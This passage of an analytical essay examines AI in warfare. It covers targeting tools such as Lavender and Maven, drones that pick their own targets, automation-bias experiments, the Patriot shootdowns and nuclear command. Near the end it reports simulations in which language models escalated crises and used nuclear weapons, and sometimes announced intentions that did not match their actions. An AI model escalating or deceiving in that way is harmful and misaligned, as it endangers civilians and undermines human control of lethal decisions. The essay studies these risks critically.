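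It is doubtful that the pace of bombing helped to win the war. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November, almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The software may have found targets as designed, but finding them didn't show whether destroying them would make Iran give in.

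### Target lists in Gaza

The most specific claims about hasty approvals come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, one of the two Israeli targeting tools that Project Ploughshares named. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost like a human decision, despite knowing that it was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

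The ten hypothetical reviewers could check all 37,000 names in under three shifts if they spent 20 seconds on each name, but would need 37 shifts if they spent 4.8 minutes. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

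Gault (2026) writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the Israel Defense Forces "told journalists" that it did not thoroughly vet Lavender's lists. But the article links to the +972 investigation, where the admission came from anonymous officers. The military's official position is the opposite.

The two sides agree that software combined intelligence about individuals and that officers then made a decision, but they disagree about how seriously the officers took that decision. The officers and the spokesman could both have described something real, because an army can have a rule that requires careful examination and still fall into a habit of taking 20 seconds during weeks of heavy bombing. However, the 20-second figure came from one officer and may not have been typical. Records of when officers opened and closed each file could settle the question, but the military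 has not made any public.

There is firmer evidence that AI sped up the production of targets, because Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said so on the record. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war an AI system produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. Kochavi meant this as praise, but Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the ICRC, sees the trend as a danger. He told Gault that targets now appear faster and more often and that forces attack them sooner, which makes the ICRC doubt how much control people keep.

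### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has also changed the strike itself. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, until this summer the two sides had used machine vision at scale only to keep a drone on course for a target its operator had already chosen.

The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seem to have gone further. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drones to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick out a propane tank and steer into it. The wreckage had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wrecks also contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted data on them included pictures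 of the terrain, for navigation, and code that listed the kinds of object the software was meant to recognise.

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but they don't show that software chose the target, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without AI. The code is better evidence, but it reaches the public only through Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographs of the wreckage showed its product. But the wrecks that the Times showed came from drones other than the one that killed the three civilians.

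Meduza, The Insider, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all retell the same Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm the story. They also disagree about what the investigation's main outside expert, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, concluded. The Insider reports that Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed civilians. Tu.no reports her saying only that the Nvidia chips are the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI.

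*Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026), published on 3 July, before the attack, offers some support. It reports a warning from the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using autonomous drones of this type on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The report is independent of the Times and of reactions to the deaths, but it also comes from the Ukrainian side.

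Even if the investigators are right about everything, the software was searching for propane tanks, not people. Gault's statement that AI-powered Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The deaths do show what can happen when an army sends an unreliable machine into a city and has no way to call it back.

In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in those attacks or that they had killed anyone.

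Nobody has independently confirmed an attack in which a machine chose people as its targets and killed them without a human decision. Such an attack may still have happened, because a drone usually destroys itself when it hits, along with the evidence of who or what chose the target. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza says no deaths from those attacks have been reported so far.

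### Accuracy and civilian deaths

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes strikes more accurate as well as faster. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led American forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that AI should have a role in selecting targets because it can search far more data than people can. More data could show that a suspicious truck delivers bread every morning. Persi Paoli and colleagues see the same potential for legal checks. For instance, a program could compare every target with recent images and public maps, as thoroughly for the thousandth as for the first, and stop the process when it finds a school. Such a check might have saved the children in Minab.

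The available record does not show that AI has reduced harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that an early version of Maven did so in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays figures from The Intercept, which worked with Airwars on the story. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

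Most of that increase came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which a more accurate system should have lowered. But President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the rules for strikes there had been stricter until then. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. The figures therefore can't show that Maven increased the harm to civilians, but they also give no sign that it reduced it.

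In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm labourer who survived the attack, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it.

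In 2024 an American official said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Such disclosures are rare, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not.

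## How well people check a machine's recommendations

Requiring a person to approve the software's recommendations guards against its mistakes only if that person notices them. Psychologists have run many experiments, mostly with civilians, on how well people notice such mistakes, and a case from a real war is also well documented.

Automation bias can lead an officer to approve a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank, or to overlook a real tank because the software didn't mark it. The opposite error, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct advice, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected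 the identification.

### Experiments on identifying targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

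People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people easier to sway. But some of the changes were improvements, since the advice was often correct. The task was also hard: participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Many were guessing, so it made sense for them to take advice.

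In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, so neither group simply approved whatever the AI recommended.

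The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than blind trust. This figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a right answer isn't a sign of distrust. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516 rounds, nearly all of them.

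People do much worse when they cannot go back to the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an opinion, which participants did not know was random. They answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

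When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. The online group's accuracy fell from an initial 65 per cent to 41 per cent in those cases. When the robot happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in it.

The experiment was close to a worst case, and Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants got no feedback that might have shown them the robot was unreliable, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. Those who changed their answers had been less sure than those who kept them. An analyst with the original footage is in a much better position than the participants were, but an officer with twenty seconds and a score is not.

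Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), including one at Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Participants received advice that was labelled as coming from either an AI or people and was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice on 17.9 of 40 faces when it was credited to the AI and 16.7 when it was credited to people, and the researchers found no significant difference in how closely participants followed the two sources. In earlier research, people without advice misjudged about a third of such faces, so the wrong advice seems to have raised the error rate by only about ten percentage points. An officer might defer to a confident junior analyst almost as readily as to software, but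 software can give the same wrong advice to many officers at once.

### Time pressure, fatigue and explanations

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. People changed their answer 17.7 per cent of the time when they had two seconds per pair, compared with 14.8 per cent when they had ten.

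The evidence that hurried people accept more of the machine's errors is weaker. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after the advice by 44 per cent of its starting level when they had two seconds, and by 31 per cent when they had ten. But each participant saw only two such errors per time limit, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of confidence was clearer. People who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for those who had been certain.

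There is less evidence on workload. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, participants became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. Automatic cues didn't improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues held up when they were tired.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Presumably people stop looking for mistakes they rarely find.

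Having opaque software give reasons for its recommendations can lead people to accept more of its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, explained them. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. Seeing the footage would probably help an officer more than reading a fluent paragraph about it.

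In *Computer says, “war”?*, an article on decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that people will defer even more to systems that seem human. The drone experiment only slightly supports this. Online participants changed their decisions in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

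### How far these results carry over to combat

Most people in experiments on checking a machine's recommendations are not experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies, found that 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, and that about a third only simulated an AI. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the collected studies showed automation bias and four did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work, which suggests that professional analysts do better than participants paid to finish quickly. But even experts can defer to a mistaken machine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

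The experiments don't show that officers in a war would give way to 67 per cent of wrong recommendations. Officers know their sensors, can ask questions, and care more about the outcome than a participant earning a small payment. But they may also be exhausted and under pressure from a commander who wants more targets. The robot in the drone experiment did no better than chance, while a fielded system may be right so often that its errors are hard to spot. The experiments are better evidence about which conditions make checking worse, and a lack of access to the original evidence seems to be among the most damaging.

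Commanders' policies can also lead officers to approve doubtful targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think that early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds for each Lavender target were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful target may have been following policy rather than showing bias.

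### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot followed programmed rules and had nothing like today's AI, but its crews had much the same job as officers who now check targets recommended by AI.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering coded radio queries, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Tornado's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of just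 the ones Iraq had.

The crew's screen now showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the transponder and got no reply. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

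*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item published by DVIDS, reported that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement and that American investigators found no negligence. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

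John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led a later study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before a launch. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. FlightGlobal dates this to 2 April and adds that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the jet.

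Automation bias explains only part of this. The first crew had little evidence against the computer's label, and the officer in the second case either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. An Army board wanted to reprimand that officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair. Hawley puts more blame on the Army, which had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War and ignored a warning he wrote in 1992. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded the system had too much autonomy.

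Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with a person at the controls. The Army had this problem without using any AI, and it is very close to what Geiss fears.

### What better checking is worth

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of the mistakes would approve 70 wrong targets, 50 more than the 20 approved by reviewers who catch 80 per cent.

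The catch rate alone isn't enough to judge reviewers by, since someone who rejects everything catches every mistake. Suppose the weaker reviewers also reject 2 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, and the stronger ones 10 per cent. The weaker reviewers then approve 882 correct targets and 70 wrong ones, so 7.4 per cent of the strikes are mistakes. The stronger reviewers approve 810 correct targets and 20 wrong ones, so 2.4 per cent are mistakes. With the stronger reviewers, the army gives up 72 more valid targets and avoids 50 wrong ones. That looks like a good trade if the targets are suspected militants at home with their families, but a worse one if they are rocket launchers about to fire on a town.

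A software upgrade could lead reviewers to miss more mistakes. If it cut the software's mistakes from 100 to 50, but reviewers came to trust it so much that their catch rate dropped from 80 to 30 per cent, they would miss 35 mistakes instead of 20.

### Remedies and what they cost

A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer can learn something by waiting. In the face-matching experiment, people's final accuracy was 77.6 per cent with two seconds per pair and 79.8 per cent with ten, but both times the faces had vanished before the advice appeared. Over Kuwait, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because new radar data kept arriving. An army can usually take five minutes per target when it is checking a list of buildings, but against a real anti-radiation missile, waiting one minute could have killed the Patriot crew.

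Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the recommendation, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But participants in their own study had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and still deferred to it in most disagreements. Deciding first is probably not enough unless the reviewer can also look at the evidence again.

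An independent second source gives the reviewer something to check the recommendation against. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a statistical combination of separate human and machine judgments beat either one alone. The judgments must be separate, however. Two reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of 100 mistakes would together miss 49 if their oversights were unrelated, but about 70 if both relied on the same old map. Checking a second source may take a few seconds if it is another database, or hours if a drone has to fly over the site.

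The case for a daily cap on targets rests mostly on arithmetic, and experiments on caps are hard to find. If a proper review takes ten minutes, ten reviewers can handle 480 targets in an eight-hour shift, and a cap of 480 would stop a commander from asking for 1,000. A cap could also slow an army more than any other remedy, because it would apply even when the next target was urgent. Commanders in a desperate battle would probably suspend it. An army that tied the cap to its number of trained reviewers could at least raise it by adding more of them.

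Displaying the software's uncertainty takes almost no time. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians changed their answers almost equally often in both cases. So a warning about reliability seems to help people who have learned how to use it. The displayed figure also has to be accurate in the current war, not just in the developer's test data, so that nine in ten targets marked 90 per cent certain turn out to be correct.

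Training takes time before a war rather than during a strike, and Persi Paoli and colleagues include it among their recommendations to governments. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that West Point's teaching was the cause. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences could still explain it. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short course might backfire by teaching officers just enough about AI to trust it. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley writes that the Army didn't make the training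 much longer.

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took the most drastic step and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

### The mistakes people make without AI

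Supporters of military AI can object that much of this evidence compares human reviewers with a perfect standard. People misidentified targets long before software began proposing them. In the face-matching experiment, the system alone was right 92.3 per cent of the time, but people using it were right only 78.9 per cent of the time, because they overruled many of its correct answers and failed to fix most of its errors.

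This is a serious objection, but it assumes the software is as accurate in use as it was in testing. The Patriot computer followed its own criteria when it labelled the Tornado a missile. A person who knew that friendly aircraft were flying home that night, and had a working link to headquarters, could have supplied the information the criteria left out. Human review is most valuable when the person has information the software lacks, and a face-matching test with no outside information gives people little chance to show that value.

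A fair comparison would use past cases in which investigators later established the truth. Researchers would randomly assign trained officers to judge those cases without software, with software at wartime speed, or with software and enough time and sources to check it. They would also test the software alone. The software's mistakes would have to be about as rare as in real use, and the sessions as long as real shifts. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, then multiply each error rate by the number of targets each arrangement handles in a day. If the officers with time to check did much better than the hurried ones, that would be strong evidence for Geiss's complaint that the margin for judgment is shrinking. If the software alone did best, the case for human approval would have to rest on law and morality instead of accuracy.

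Combat records could supply some of the cases, but they are more likely to include mistaken strikes than correct recommendations that officers rejected. A strike on the wrong house leaves witnesses and wreckage, but when an officer rejects a correct recommendation, the target usually escapes and nobody learns that the software was right.

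## AI in nuclear decisions and crises between powers

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and a leader who believes missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. That is probably why Geiss added "including in the nuclear domain" to a warning that was mostly about conventional war. Yang reported that Geiss, in his Beijing lecture, called the combination of AI, proliferation pressures and international tension "just not a good mix".

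New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the two countries' stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. The treaty had no rules on AI. It provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A government that knows less about the other side's missiles has to rely more on its own sensors and analysts.

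### From the sensor to the launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order and launch its own weapons. Governments keep most of the details secret, and the American system is the best known.

An American warning of a missile attack would normally begin with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine. Ground radars would pick up the missile some minutes later. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half that. Software has processed satellite and radar signals for decades, and machine learning might get better at telling a launch from a fire or a sunlit cloud. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI should help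 people work through data faster but must never make the decisions. His remarks are good evidence of what the command wants, but they don't show that any warning satellite already depends on machine learning.

Officers then have a few minutes to judge whether the warning is real, mainly by checking whether different kinds of sensor agree. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a training scenario as a real Soviet attack. Officers dismissed it within minutes because the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles. AI could weaken this check if the same software interpreted both satellite and radar data, since one fault could make them appear to agree.

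If the officers cannot dismiss the warning, commanders brief the leader and present the options. AI is most likely to have some influence already at this step. Erskine and Miller write that AI contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. They also cite reports that companies have tested software for predicting an adversary's attacks. Another of their examples is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI sells for planning operations and studying an enemy's weaknesses. None of these is a nuclear system, but in a crisis a president would hear from many of the same analysts, whichever weapons the two sides had.

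The American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The president proves his identity with a code, and military staff turn the order into a coded message for the launch crews. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

Missile crews check the launch order and fire. Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Russia is thought to have kept, comes closest to doing this without them. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was meant to work. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted the firing order to the remaining missiles. Perimeter used fixed rules instead of AI, and the officers would still have made the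 final decision, but nearly everything they knew would have come from the system.

### What a leader believes in the last few minutes

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for more automation. They warned that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an automated system that would carry out decisions the president had made in advance. An enemy would have less reason to strike quickly if it knew that doing so could not prevent retaliation. But a false alarm could then start a war without anyone being able to question it.

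A ban on automatic launch would leave the decision to the president, but a president with seven minutes to decide and a screen showing a 97 per cent chance of attack would have little basis for refusing to launch.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. This is plausible in the hours or days before a launch, when faster conventional fighting could move too quickly for diplomats to respond. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long leaders have to decide, and AI might even help. If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, the leader would have three more minutes to think.

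Garcia also expects AI to make false alarms more likely. Software trained on one kind of data can fail badly on another, and no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train it on simulations and missile tests. But AI could reduce false alarms if it recognised harmless events better than older software does, and Garcia gives no figures for either possibility.

Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and that the system would always detect one but also gives one serious false alarm every ten years. Over a thousand years there would be about a hundred false alarms and one real one, so a given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance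 would still be only about 9 per cent. A leader could easily confuse "this system is almost never wrong" with "this alarm is almost certainly right". An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so an alarm is also more likely to be real, and the leader has to estimate by how much.

Garcia also worries about the stability of relations between states that hide weapons so they can retaliate after an attack. If AI could find submarines or mobile launchers by searching huge amounts of sensor data, their owner might fear losing them and plan to fire sooner. This could happen even if the software couldn't find them, as long as the owner believed it could. Garcia also mentions hacking, since false information planted by an intruder might be as dangerous as a faulty sensor.

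A crisis could also start outside the nuclear forces. Erskine and Miller describe how autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles might react to each other in unintended ways, or how an automated reply to a cyberattack might start a conflict. The leaders of two nuclear powers would then have to work out whether the other side had acted deliberately.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that monitored the satellites. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations with the United States were terrible because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was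 right. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov told Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. But he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had flaws. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had much less reason to doubt the computer's label.

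The case shows that a person under extreme pressure can overrule a high-confidence computer warning by using knowledge the computer lacks. But it is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the alarm on, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation or reached the same conclusion he did. Much of the detail also comes from what he remembered years later.

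One success also does not show how often people would catch such errors. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. A defender of automation could add that programmers can now program a computer to account for the two things that mattered that night, the expected size of a first strike and the appearance of sunlit clouds. However, they can do so because the false alarm happened, and the next one may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

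A better machine might have been harder for Petrov to disbelieve, since he doubted the satellites partly because he knew their faults.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model in charge of all eight. Each day, the countries chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

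All five models in the study escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare and came most often from a raw version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The models, which also included GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about the models a government could use today.

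In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended. The simulation also included accidents, in which an action turned out more severe than the model had chosen.

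At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its attacks more severe than it had chosen. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. When threatened, they escalated more often than they complied.

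GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all to the other models, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply as time ran out and won three-quarters of them. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaved under a deadline.

There are good reasons not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. Payne wrote the scenarios, the list of possible actions and the accident rule, and different choices might have produced less nuclear use. Twenty-one games is also a small sample for three models and two time settings. Nothing real was at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Above all, no government has announced a plan to let a language model decide on nuclear strikes. Payne accepts that researchers need to calibrate such simulations against how people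 reason.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 214 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The people and the models agreed on much of the general approach but often chose different actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Because the crisis was fictional, even the experts' choices are an uncertain guide to what leaders would do in a real one.

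The simulations are more useful as a test of language models as advisers. A staff that asks a model for options in a crisis may get more aggressive ones from one model than from another, or from the same model if the question includes a deadline. The leader may never see how the staff worded the question.

### What states have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement at a meeting in Lima. It was the first such statement the United States and China had made together. The following year, the UN General Assembly addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command in a resolution.

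| Promise or appeal | What people are to control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions count as critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, analysis and advice |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command systems, with no AI able to start an attack by itself | Everything, for states that ignore it, since the resolution isn't binding |
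| Trump and Xi, 2026, as an American official described it | Any "major military operation" | What counts as major, and what the person has to do |

The 2022 promise is the strongest of these on paper because it covers "informing" a decision, which should include an officer's judgment of whether a warning is real. The Biden-Xi sentence would allow software to assess the warning, write the briefing and recommend a response, as long as a president made the decision. It is still useful because it rules out an automatic launch and gives the two governments something to build on. But it defines no terms and provides for no inspections, and neither government could easily check the other's software.

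Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither the 2022 promise nor the one made in Lima. That doesn't mean any of them plans to let AI launch missiles.

The First Committee approved the resolution on nuclear command in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's warheads, were among those that voted against it. A year earlier, Garcia notes, 165 states had backed a general resolution on military AI and only two had opposed it. Geiss's claim in Beijing that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command therefore needs some qualification. Many do agree, but governments can accept the principle and still refuse to let other states define it, and the United States voted against the resolution even though it had already promised human control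 in its own words.

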